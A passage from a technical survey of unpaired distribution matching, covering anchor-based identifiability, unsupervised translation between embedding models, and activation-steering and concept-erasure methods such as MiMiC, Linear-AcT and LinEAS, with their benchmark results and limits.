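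2. Matching the distributions leaves two possible transformations for each coordinate, one that keeps the ranks in order and one that reverses them. With D coordinates there are then at most D! × 2ᴰ candidates.
3. Each wrong candidate agrees with the true map only on a set of probability zero. A reversal leaves only the median in place, and an exchange of two coordinates requires their values to satisfy an exact equation. A randomly drawn anchor therefore rules out every wrong candidate with probability one.

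In two dimensions, suppose the source is a round normal distribution centred on zero and the true map adds 3 to each coordinate. Step 2 leaves 2! × 2² = 8 candidates. If the anchor is the point (0.5, 1.2), its counterpart is (3.5, 4.2). The eight candidates send the anchor to eight different places, so only the true map sends it to (3.5, 4.2). Reversing the first coordinate, for example, sends it to (2.5, 4.2), and exchanging the two coordinates sends it to (4.2, 3.5). The reflection that the anchor alone could not rule out mixes the two coordinates, so step 1 has already excluded it.

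The last step is less secure for real images. Most pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are black, so exchanging two black pixels leaves the anchor unchanged. The theorem avoids such ties by assuming continuous values, but in practice the rest of the distribution has to rule out the exchange. The theorem also assumes unlimited unpaired data and an error-free anchor, as Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge.

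Training a network to have a sparse Jacobian is expensive if done directly, since computing the full table takes a separate backward pass for every input or output. Shrestha and colleagues instead nudge a random set of S inputs together and penalise the total change in the output. If J is the Jacobian, D the number of inputs and T the largest number of inputs that influence any one output, the expected number of outputs that respond, multiplied by D/S, lies between

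(1 − (S − 1)(T − 1) / (2(D − 1))) ‖J‖₀ and ‖J‖₀,

where ‖J‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries. For the digits they used 32 × 32 images, so D = 1,024, and nudged 102 pixels at a time. If each output depends on one pixel, the estimate is exact. If some depend on ten, it could be as low as 56% of the true count.

In a synthetic test with two coordinates, a single anchor reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. The test on digits and their rotated copies also separated the effects of the anchor and the sparsity penalty:

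| Training objective | Pixel error |
|---|---|
| Matching the distributions | 0.50 |
| Matching, with the sparsity penalty | 0.63 |
| Matching, with one anchor | 0.65 |
| Matching, with both | 0.20 |

Neither addition helped on its own, as the theory predicts. However, rotating an image by 90 degrees only moves pixels, so each output pixel depends on exactly one input pixel. This is the most favourable case for the sparsity assumption. The error of 0.20 may also overstate how well the method works. When Shrestha and colleagues tried five other random anchors, with 20,000 training steps instead of 50,000, the average error was 0.367. Because the five results were fairly close together, they conclude that the choice of anchor matters little. But 0.367 is no better than the 0.35 that the method with digit labels achieved, and the test does not separate the effect of the anchors from that of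 the shorter training.

Turning outlines of shoes into photographs of shoes rotated by 90 degrees is harder, since an outline does not determine colour or material. Results were scored with LPIPS, which compares the output with the true photograph in the features of an image-recognition network; lower is better. The score was 0.40 with one anchor, 0.39 with two, 0.38 with five and 0.32 with ten. Three other translators, CycleGAN, StarGAN-v2 and ZeroDIM, scored 0.65, 0.39 and 0.38. Ten anchors were enough to beat all three, while one anchor beat only CycleGAN. Diversified distribution matching, with the type of shoe as its label, did slightly better than ten anchors, at 0.29. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for extra anchors to maps that are only approximately sparse and to imperfect training.

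They also translated between two measurements of human lung cancer cells, gene activity and DNA accessibility. Measuring a cell destroys it, so pairs are hard to obtain. Again, an anchor gave a meaningful improvement only when combined with the sparsity penalty.

How plausible is a sparse Jacobian? Shrestha and colleagues point to rotations and warps of an image, to the removal of noise, and to translation between languages, where a word usually depends on a limited window of the original. These are reasonable examples, but sparsity is a property of the coordinates as much as of the map. Suppose that a map doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. Each output depends on one input. If one describes the same points with axes turned by 45 degrees, the map becomes

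(x₁, x₂) → (1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂),

and each output depends on both inputs. The condition holds in the first description and fails in the second. Pixels are natural coordinates for an image because neighbouring pixels belong together. Where the axes have no such meaning, there is little reason to expect a sparse map, except for a plain shift, which is sparse in every coordinate system.

The network's design can also conflict with the sparsity assumption. Instance normalisation, a standard component, rescales each value by statistics of the whole image, which makes every output depend on every position. Shrestha and colleagues therefore had to replace it. They note that other conditions, such as a Jacobian with perpendicular columns, could replace sparsity in the first step of the proof without changing the other two steps.

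### Rotating one irregular cloud onto another

If a map has to preserve distances, the shapes of the two populations can be enough to determine it without labels or pairs. Suppose one model places "dog", "cat" and "bank" at the corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and a second model's triangle has the same sides but no labels. Only one of the six ways to pair the corners preserves all three distances, though all six would if both triangles were equilateral.

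The same reasoning applies to whole clouds. Suppose the allowed maps are rotations about the centre, possibly combined with a reflection. If two of them match the source to the target, applying one and then the inverse of the other gives a rotation or reflection that leaves the source cloud unchanged. An irregular cloud has no such symmetry except the identity, so only one map can match. This uniqueness depends on restricting the allowed maps, because other kinds of map can leave even an irregular cloud unchanged.

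When two models process different texts and their activations form a round normal cloud, matching the distributions cannot identify the right map, because every rotation leaves the cloud unchanged. A larger sample doesn't help. The distances between individual points could still reveal the pairs if both models had processed the same texts. If the cloud is normal but has a different spread along each of 768 axes, one can pair the axes by their spread but cannot tell which end of each is which, so 2⁷⁶⁸ maps still match exactly. Recovering the map from different texts requires a lopsided distribution, such as one with skewed axes or clusters of unequal size.

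The first large test involved word vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) trained a linear map to make the vectors of one language indistinguishable from those of another. They then treated pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary, fitted a rotation to it, and repeated the process. To correct for words that are near neighbours of many others, they rescaled the similarities "to balance out overly dense neighbors", as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) puts it. The resulting map between English and Spanish was about as accurate as one fitted to a real bilingual dictionary.

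Unpaired matching did not work for every pair of languages. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that the method translated almost no words correctly from English to Finnish or Estonian. Accuracy depended strongly on how similar the two languages' clouds of word vectors were in shape. Starting from words spelled identically in both languages, such as names and numerals, greatly improved the results for the difficult pairs. These words in effect serve as anchor pairs that need no manual translation.

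### Translating between text-embedding models

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, and search engines use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. Different models produce incompatible embeddings for the same passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could translate embeddings from one model's space to another's without any pairs, meaning embeddings of the same passage from both models. Their method, vec2vec, learned from a million embeddings from each model, with no passages in common.

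Like CycleGAN, vec2vec uses discriminators and a round-trip loss. It also passes both kinds of embedding through a shared intermediate space, where further discriminators are trained to distinguish them. Its most distinctive addition is a penalty for changing how similar two embeddings are to each other during translation. This penalty pushes the map towards a rotation, though the design doesn't require it to be one.

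Jha and colleagues tested the result by retrieval. They translated each embedding, found the nearest match among the target model's embeddings of 8,192 passages, and checked whether both came from the same passage. Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 attempts.

Three of their five main models, GTE, Stella and E5, are based on the same network, BERT. Between these three, retrieval is at least 99% accurate without any translation at all, so they are a poor test. Among the 14 directions that connect models with different underlying networks, leaving the embeddings unchanged gives an accuracy of 0%. For vec2vec the figures are:

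| Passages | Candidates | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 95% | 82% and 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 92% | 53% and 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 21% | 1% and 60% |

The translators had trained only on the first kind of passage, and there they came close to recovering the true map from unpaired data. They did far better than the image translators did on rotated digits, and on a stricter test, which checks individual items and not just their class.

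Optimal transport did badly at the same task. Jha and colleagues gave several algorithms an advantage by supplying embeddings of the same passages from both models, so that a perfect pairing existed. One of them, Gromov-Wasserstein, compares distances within each model's embeddings, so the two spaces need not share coordinates. For models with different underlying networks, accuracy was still 0%. The distances contained the information needed to find the pairs, but 8,192 points have far too many possible pairings to search.

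Jha and colleagues tested which parts of vec2vec mattered by removing them one at a time for translation from GTE to GTR, a model based on a different network. The complete method was 91% accurate. Accuracy fell to 0% when they removed any one of the penalty on similarities, the round-trip loss, or the discriminators in the shared space. These results don't establish that each part is indispensable, because a failure could be partly bad luck. Training often fails even with every part in place. When they trained 15 translators between unrelated models from different random starts, only three reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, compared with 14 out of 15 for related models.

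The published accuracies come from the best of several starts. Known pairs make the best start easy to identify, but someone without any pairs would need another way to choose it. Accuracy also rose with the amount of data, from 1% with 10,000 embeddings from GTE to 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, repeated the main experiment with a simpler method that depends much more openly on the shape of the clouds. It has no discriminators and learns a single linear map:

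1. Shift each cloud so that its centre is at zero, and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Divide each cloud into 20 clusters. Find the pairing of the clusters that best preserves the similarities between their centres.
3. Describe every embedding by its similarity to the 20 centres. These descriptions are comparable across the two models, because the centres are now paired.
4. Pair each source embedding with the average of the 50 target embeddings whose descriptions are closest to its own. Fit a rotation to these approximate pairs.
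5. Translate the source embeddings, find their nearest neighbours in the target cloud, fit a new rotation, and repeat.

The similarities between the cluster centres are enough to find a good pairing of the clusters. Single attempts are unreliable, so Dar repeats the clustering 30 times and combines the results. Matching clusters can succeed where pairing thousands of separate points failed, because the two sets share broad themes but no individual sentence has a true partner in the other set.

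Across the same 14 directions, Dar's accuracy averaged 98% and was never below 96%. The method used 60,000 sentences, including those for testing, and ran in under ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results, except between GTR and GTE, where some runs reached only about 90% accuracy until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30. The experiment confirms that the task can be solved without pairs. It does not test whether vec2vec solves it reliably, because Dar took vec2vec's figures from Jha and colleagues instead of retraining it.

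A map close to a rotation does at least as well as a neural network that is free to bend the space, which also supports the explanation in terms of shape. The two clouds must have nearly the same shape, and that shape must be irregular enough to determine the rotation. One might expect models trained on the same kind of text for the same purpose to meet both requirements. CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, seems to meet them less well. Vec2vec's accuracy was between 0% and 35% when translating into CLIP's space and between 0% and 72% when translating out of it.

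A high average similarity can hide a failure to match individual records. Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For translation from GTR to E5, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and its true counterpart was 0.83 on the web questions and 0.82 on the medical records. Yet retrieval accuracy was 84% on the web questions and only 1% on the medical records. The medical records are probably so alike that a translated embedding is nearly as close to the embedding of the wrong patient's record as to that of the right one.

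## Steering language models by matching distributions, 2023 to 2025

A steering map works inside one model, so the source and target activations share the same coordinates and researchers don't have to recover a rotation between two models. But they usually fit the map without paired examples, and unlike the designers of the embedding translators, they seldom have true counterparts to check its outputs against.

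### How to fit and apply a steering map

To make a model less toxic, one would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Collect a set of toxic texts and a set of non-toxic texts. The two sets need not correspond in any way.
2. Run every text through the model and record its activations at a chosen layer. Reduce each text to a single activation, either by taking the last token's or by averaging over all tokens.
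3. Choose a map T that moves the toxic activations, as a population, towards the non-toxic ones.
4. While the model writes, replace the activation h at that layer with T(h). The later layers then compute the next token from the changed activation.

A few hundred sentences can be enough, according to Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, a summary of one such method.

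The activations in step 4 may differ from those in step 2. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted their maps to the last tokens of complete sentences, but applied them at every token as the model generated text. They suggest that this difference may have weakened their results. They steered an activation only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one, since harmless text needs no change.

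### Adding the difference of means

The simplest map adds the same vector to every activation:

T(h) = h + (μ_Q − μ_P),

where μ_P is the average source activation and μ_Q the average target activation. The steered activations then have the same mean as the target. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this vector as a widely used choice.

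Singh and colleagues proved that, among all affine maps Wh + b that move the mean activation from μ_P to μ_Q, adding μ_Q − μ_P to every activation gives the smallest average squared change. The average squared change equals the squared length of the average change plus the variance of the change. Matching the means fixes the average change at μ_Q − μ_P, so the total is smallest when the variance is zero and every activation moves by the same vector.

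A constant shift adds the same vector to every source activation. This preserves the differences between activations, so the shift cannot swap an input about rain with one about money. If changing the style should add a common vector plus a remainder that depends on the content, the shift adds only the common vector, and each shifted activation differs from its correct counterpart by that input's remainder.

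*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering succeeds more often when the activation differences of individual training pairs point in directions similar to their average. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that steering vectors have the opposite of the intended effect for some concepts.

Pairs can thus reveal whether a constant shift is suitable, but they do not affect the shift itself. A popular method called contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from pairs of prompts and averages the difference within each pair. If aᵢ is the source activation and bᵢ the target activation of pair i, then

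average of (bᵢ − aᵢ) = average of bᵢ − average of aᵢ.

Shuffling the pairs leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so CAA would compute the same vector from scrambled pairs.

Keeping the differences between activations also does not guarantee that the model's later layers will preserve everything else. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict, before anyone uses a steering vector, which other behaviours it will strengthen or suppress.

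### Steering and erasure

Equal means are also the basis of concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept from the activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can detect a concept if and only if the average activation is the same with and without it. Here, "detect" means to achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss. The "if" direction follows because a linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score at the class average, so equal class averages give equal average scores.

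Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), equalises the averages with the smallest possible change. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here W does the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it, P projects onto the direction to be removed, and μ is the average of all activations.

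Erasure changes the activations of both populations, whereas steering changes only those of the source, here the toxic texts. Suppose the activations have a single coordinate, with mean 0 for toxic texts and mean 3 for equally many non-toxic ones. LEACE sends every text to 1.5, which removes all the information in that coordinate, while a mean shift adds 3 to the toxic texts and leaves the others unchanged. With thousands of coordinates, LEACE removes only one direction. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that can't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text after erasure may write more toxic text.

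Erasure makes more sense for fairness. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, and a classifier then predicted each person's profession. They measured bias as the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier predicted correctly. Erasure reduced this bias from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but bias rose to 0.158.

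Equal averages over the whole population may hide differences within each profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied this problem in chest X-rays, where the task is to diagnose a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without one have a collapsed lung. If the average activation depends only on the diagnosis, and is a for a collapsed lung and b otherwise, then the averages for the two groups are

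with a tube: 0.8a + 0.2b
without a tube: 0.2a + 0.8b

These are equal only if a = b, and then no linear classifier can predict the diagnosis. Luo and Ren used the same arithmetic for label shift. An eraser that equalises the overall averages must therefore destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues found that LEACE left such traces in the chest X-rays and in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

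### Matching means and covariances

A mean shift ignores how widely the activations spread and which coordinates vary together. The covariance matrix records both. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for the affine map that matches the means and the covariance matrices with the least average squared change. They call the result MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". With Σ_P for the source covariance and Σ_Q for the target covariance, it is

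T(h) = μ_Q + W(h − μ_P), where

W = Σ_P^(−½) (Σ_P^(½) Σ_Q Σ_P^(½))^(½) Σ_P^(−½).

The power ½ of a covariance matrix is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is the original, and the power −½ is the inverse of that square root. Computing WΣ_PW, the covariance of the steered activations, confirms the formula, because the outer factors cancel and leave Σ_Q.

With a single coordinate the formula is much simpler, since W is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. Let the source have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Then MiMiC is 2x + 3. The table compares it with a mean shift and a mirror image:

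| Map | Output mean | Output standard deviation | Input −1 goes to | Input 1 goes to | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 2x + 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 − 2x | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 18 |

The mirror image matches the mean and the spread as well as MiMiC does. In higher dimensions, for any rotation or reflection R, the matrix Σ_Q^(½)RΣ_P^(−½) matches the covariances. MiMiC uses the one of these matrices that moves the activations least.

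If both populations are normally distributed, MiMiC is the optimal transport map between them, because means and covariances determine a normal distribution. Using MiMiC to find each input's counterpart therefore relies on the same assumption as optimal transport, that the true counterpart is nearby once any common shift is removed. Optimal transport has since become a common way to choose steering maps, even for models that control robots, as in *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026).

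Real activations are not normally distributed, so some mismatch remains. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) gives an idea of how large it can be, although it compares activations from successive layers rather than from two styles. At the output end of the small model Pythia-160m, the same kind of map accounted for 39% of the movement from one layer's activations to the next layer's.

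A second difficulty is that a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred texts. Singh and colleagues reduced the activations of the larger model they studied, Llama 2, to 768 coordinates. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) uses the same transport map to stop models from describing objects that are not in a picture. It works in a smaller subspace and adjusts each estimated covariance towards one with equal variance in every direction.

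### Professions, neighbours and toxic continuations

Singh and colleagues tested their maps on the same kind of biographies, which cover 28 professions. They used a small neural network to guess the gender, moved the activations of men's biographies towards those of women's, and then trained a new classifier to predict the profession. The tests were on BERT and GPT-2, which were already old models, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

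| | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: gap | Llama 2 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.168 | 0.676 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.795 |
| Mean shift | 0.141 | 0.797 | 0.094 | 0.670 | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 0.785 | 0.070 | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.783 |

For BERT and Llama 2, most of the improvement came from matching covariances. For GPT-2, the mean shift already achieved most of it.

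The gap compares success rates between two groups, whereas accuracy compares the prediction for each biography with that person's real profession. If the map had sent male nurses to the region of female surgeons and male surgeons to that of female nurses, the new classifier could not easily have labelled both genders correctly. Accuracy fell from 0.799 to 0.785, which is therefore good evidence that the map mostly preserved professions. But the labels record only which of 28 professions each person has, so two surgeons could exchange their universities, specialisms and prizes without affecting accuracy.

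Singh and colleagues also checked the gender of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours. After MiMiC, about 52% had the same gender as the biography itself, as expected by chance in a collection that is 52% male. They also proved a weaker version of this result, that when the two groups have matching means and covariances, the average squared distance between two activations is the same whether they come from the same group or from different groups. Checking neighbours tests whether the two groups' activations are well mixed, but not whether a biography is close to its own counterpart.

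The toxicity experiment used GPT-2 large and 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 short continuations of each. The probability of a toxic continuation fell from 0.25 to 0.16 with the mean shift and to 0.09 with MiMiC. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the mean shift and to 30.7 with MiMiC. A competing method, DExperts, reached a toxicity probability of 0.02 with a perplexity of 27.2, but it needs additional trained models. All these numbers measure only the outputs, so exchanging the continuations of two prompts would not change them, provided that the scores ignored the prompts.

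### Linear-AcT: sorting each coordinate

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoided the large covariance matrix by treating every coordinate separately. Their method, Linear-AcT, needs only two numbers per coordinate, a scale ω and a shift β. To find them, it sorts the n source values and the n target values from lowest to highest, pairs them by rank, and fits a straight line to the pairs. If a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the values of rank i, it minimises

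Σᵢ (b₍ᵢ₎ − ωa₍ᵢ₎ − β)².

Pairing by rank is optimal transport in one dimension. Suppose that three texts have source values −1, 0 and 1, and that the target values are 1, 3 and 5. These have the same means and standard deviations as in the last example. The fitted line is again 2x + 3, but the true pairs may be different:

| Text | Source value | True counterpart | Value assigned by sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
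| A | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A line through the true pairs would be 3 − 2x, but Linear-AcT returns 3 + 2x because sorting removes the link between each value and its text.

Some training data for steering come in pairs, but matching distributions can ignore the pairing. To teach an image generator a style, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues used 2,048 captions as the source and the same captions with words describing the style added as the target. Each caption had a known counterpart, but sorting the activations to match them ignored these pairs.

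Linear-AcT cannot rearrange inputs arbitrarily, because it keeps their order in every coordinate. Each output coordinate depends on a single input coordinate, and the fitted scale is never negative, so the map never flips a coordinate. This rules out almost all the rearrangements that could produce a wrong match. It also rules out the right map if that map involves a rotation, as *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) notes.

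Matching the distribution of every coordinate does not guarantee that the joint distributions match. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both populations, but their correlation is 0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target. Each coordinate already matches, so Linear-AcT changes nothing. Yet the difference between the two coordinates has a variance of 0.4 in the source and 3.6 in the target. In *TraceRouter++*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also transport activations one coordinate at a time, which they present as an approximation that assumes a form of independence between the coordinates.

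To steer several layers, Linear-AcT fits the first layer's map, runs the texts through the model again with that map in place, fits the next layer's map to the resulting activations, and repeats this for each later layer. The user can also choose a strength λ between 0 and 1. Linear-AcT then replaces each activation a with (1 − λ)a + λT(a), where T is the fitted map. When used to remove a property, it leaves values outside the range of the source data unchanged, because the fitted line is least reliable there.

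### What the Linear-AcT benchmarks measure

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues ran Google's Gemma2-2B and Meta's Llama3-8B on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic language. They also tested the steered models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| | Gemma2-2B: toxic outputs | Gemma2-2B: MMLU | Llama3-8B: toxic outputs | Llama3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 53.1 | 5.80% | 65.3 |
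| Mean shift | 0.54% | 51.6 | 1.38% | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 51.3 | 1.35% | 64.5 |

On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of 7.5, while a plain mean shift did slightly better, at 7.7. Toxic and non-toxic activations have different spreads in this model, so Linear-AcT matches the distributions more closely than a mean shift does, but the closer match had no visible benefit. When a language model judged toxicity instead of the classifier, the measured reduction under Linear-AcT was smaller, from 13.4% to 4.1% of outputs, a factor of about three.

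The toxicity rate is an average over outputs, so it tests the population rather than individual inputs. MMLU does test individual inputs, because every question has a correct answer, but exam questions are not toxic. The fall from 53.1 to 51.3 therefore measures damage to text that needed no steering, not whether toxic inputs keep their meaning. It is also a net figure, so the model may have lost more than 1.8 points' worth of correct answers and gained others.

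Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues also steered towards truthfulness, and here matching the spread helped a little. Gemma2-2B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 21.1% to 25.1% with a mean shift and to 26.0% with Linear-AcT. (Apple describes the latter as a 4.9-fold increase, but it is an increase of 4.9 percentage points.)

One of their illustrations shows how steering can replace the content of a text. They steered a story opening towards football at three strengths. Without steering, the story is about an old man who gathers mushrooms in a forest. At half strength it is about a woman who plays football at weekends, and at full strength it is about football on television. The target was a topic, so some change of content was intended, but nothing in the method requires the story to keep the same character when the topic changes. Language model outputs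 also vary between runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The image experiments come closer to testing whether each input keeps its meaning. With Stable Diffusion XL, the share of images that a classifier recognised as having the requested style rose from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt, which did not mention the style. The style rate describes the images as a group, whereas prompt similarity compares each image with its own prompt, so swapping the images of two different prompts would normally lower the similarity.

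The 80% figure is still hard to interpret. A perfect watercolour of a cat may score lower against a plain description of the cat than a photograph would, so part of the loss may come from the style. If the prompt mentions only a cat on a keyboard, the score may miss a change to a different cat or room. An average similarity can also hide individual failures, as it did for the medical records that vec2vec translated.

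### LinEAS: training all layers together

Linear-AcT fits each layer's map without considering its effect on later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, introduced linear end-to-end activation steering (LinEAS), which trains the maps of all layers at once. Each map still has one scale and one shift per coordinate. A training step works like this:

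1. Run a batch of source texts through the model with all the maps in place.
2. Run a batch of target texts through the unmodified model.
3. At every layer, sort the two sets of values for each coordinate, and take the average squared difference between values of equal rank.
4. Add up these differences over all coordinates and layers, and adjust all the maps to reduce the total.

Each layer of the model mixes coordinates, so this loss can detect mismatches that Linear-AcT would miss. If the next layer computes the difference between the two correlated coordinates above, that difference will have the wrong variance and the loss will be high. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which describes the method, reports that summing one-dimensional distances gave more robust results than Sinkhorn divergences, a standard measure for comparing joint distributions directly.

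Checking more layers does not solve the problem of wrong counterparts. Suppose the first map matches the joint distribution exactly but sends inputs about rain to activations for inputs about money. The later layers are unmodified and receive the target distribution, so their activations also have the target distribution. The loss is zero at every layer, just as it is for the right map. The training data do not identify the right counterparts either, since the abstract of the final version, *LinEAS*, presents learning from small amounts of unpaired data as an aim of the method.

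A loss can compare activations individually when the right output is already known. For texts that need no steering, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) extends LinEAS with a penalty that compares each activation with its original value. The loss for texts that do need steering still compares only distributions.

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues fitted LinEAS to just 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives the share of toxic outputs on 2,546 prompts designed to provoke them, and the MMLU score:

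| Model | Toxic: no steering | Toxic: Linear-AcT | Toxic: LinEAS | MMLU: no steering | MMLU: Linear-AcT | MMLU: LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 61.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 53.0 | 52.4 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6% | 11.1% | 12.1% | 48.3 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 74.3 | 73.6 | 73.6 |

LinEAS was clearly better on Gemma2-2B, and the two methods were close on the other models. Training took 564 seconds, against 16 for Linear-AcT.

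The same experiments show that a toxicity rate can be misleading on its own because, as Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues remark, random sentences are not toxic. When they applied CAA to all layers of DeepSeek-7B, only 0.3% of outputs were toxic, by far the best result for that model. But the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.5 to over 1,000, and its MMLU score fell to 23.1, slightly below the 25 expected from guessing among four answers.

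LinEAS can also learn to change fewer coordinates if training penalizes every scale that differs from 1 and every shift that differs from 0. On Qwen-7B, steering about 1% of the coordinates reduced toxicity about as much as steering all of them, and perplexity and MMLU improved. Changing fewer coordinates gives steering fewer ways to alter the content, although a single coordinate may still encode both content and style.

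For images, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues compared each steered image with the unsteered image from the same prompt, which is a more direct test of individual images than prompt similarity. LinEAS and Linear-AcT did about equally well on this measure, while LinEAS produced slightly stronger styles. Ten people then judged 100 combinations of prompt and style, choosing for each the image that best blended the two while staying faithful to the unsteered version. They preferred LinEAS in 63% of cases, Linear-AcT in 24%, and an older method that adds a constant vector in 12%. The judges saw each output beside its original, a comparison that toxicity scores don't make. But they weighed style and faithfulness in a single choice, and the image they preferred could still have lost content if the other two looked worse.

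## Which impossibility results apply to steering

Most steering benchmarks score the outputs as a group, so they can't show whether each input kept its content. Theorems about domain adaptation offer another approach, but only some apply to steering.

### From domain adaptation to steering

Suppose an engineer wants to make toxic texts non-toxic and keep the topic of each one. The parts of this problem correspond to those of domain adaptation:

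| Domain adaptation | Steering |
|---|---|
| Source inputs | Activations of toxic texts |
| Target inputs | Activations of non-toxic texts |
| Feature extractor for the source | The steering map T |
| Feature extractor for the target | The identity map, which changes nothing |
| Classifier shared by both domains | The remaining layers of the model |
| Label | Content, here the topic |

Steering applies a map T to the toxic activations and leaves the others unchanged. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues therefore applies in its version for two separate extractors, one of which is the identity. If topics occur in different proportions in the two sets and T matches the activation distributions exactly, the remaining layers must misclassify the topic of some texts.

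The target map is the identity only if steering leaves non-toxic activations unchanged. *Representation Surgery* (Singh et al.) compares applying MiMiC to every activation with applying it only to those closer to the toxic average. Selective steering reduced the probability of a toxic continuation to 0.09 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.6 to 24.2. Steering every activation reduced that probability further, to 0.03, but raised perplexity to 54.0.

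Steering also differs from domain adaptation in where the errors occur. A DANN trains its classifier on the matched features, so the errors that matching makes unavoidable may occur in either domain. Steering leaves the language model's remaining layers unchanged, and the model handles non-toxic texts exactly as before, so all the unavoidable errors occur on the steered texts.

Fixed layers cannot adapt to distorted activations, which matters for concept erasure. Several erasure methods remove the same directions from the activations but distort the rest differently. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that a linear classifier refitted after erasure, with no penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions whichever of these methods is used. Without refitting, the predictions generally differ.

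Steering also differs from the setting of Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility theorems, in which the learner does not know the target labels. An engineer who steers a model can read both sets of texts and count the topics, so those theorems do not apply directly. However, the engineer does not know which non-toxic text corresponds to each toxic one. The argument about automorphisms concerns this missing pairing, and it applies to steering unchanged.

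Steering also has a non-identifiability result that is easy to confuse with this one. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs respond to small changes in an activation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if Jv₀ = 0, the steering vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the outputs, to a linear approximation. Nobody could then tell from the outputs which vector the engineer had added. This is a problem for interpreting the vector but not for preserving content, because both vectors give the same outputs. By contrast, two exact matches that differ by an automorphism generally give different outputs for the same input.

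### A bound from counting topics

A counting argument gives a stronger bound than the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, as it does in domain adaptation. The version below is an original derivation, not a published result about steering, though there is a closely related result in fairness research.

Let c be a fixed rule that gives the correct topic for every non-toxic activation. Let pₖ be the share of toxic texts on topic k, and qₖ the share of non-toxic texts on that topic. Suppose T matches the two populations exactly.

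1. The steered activations have the same distribution as the non-toxic ones, so c assigns topic k to a share qₖ of them.
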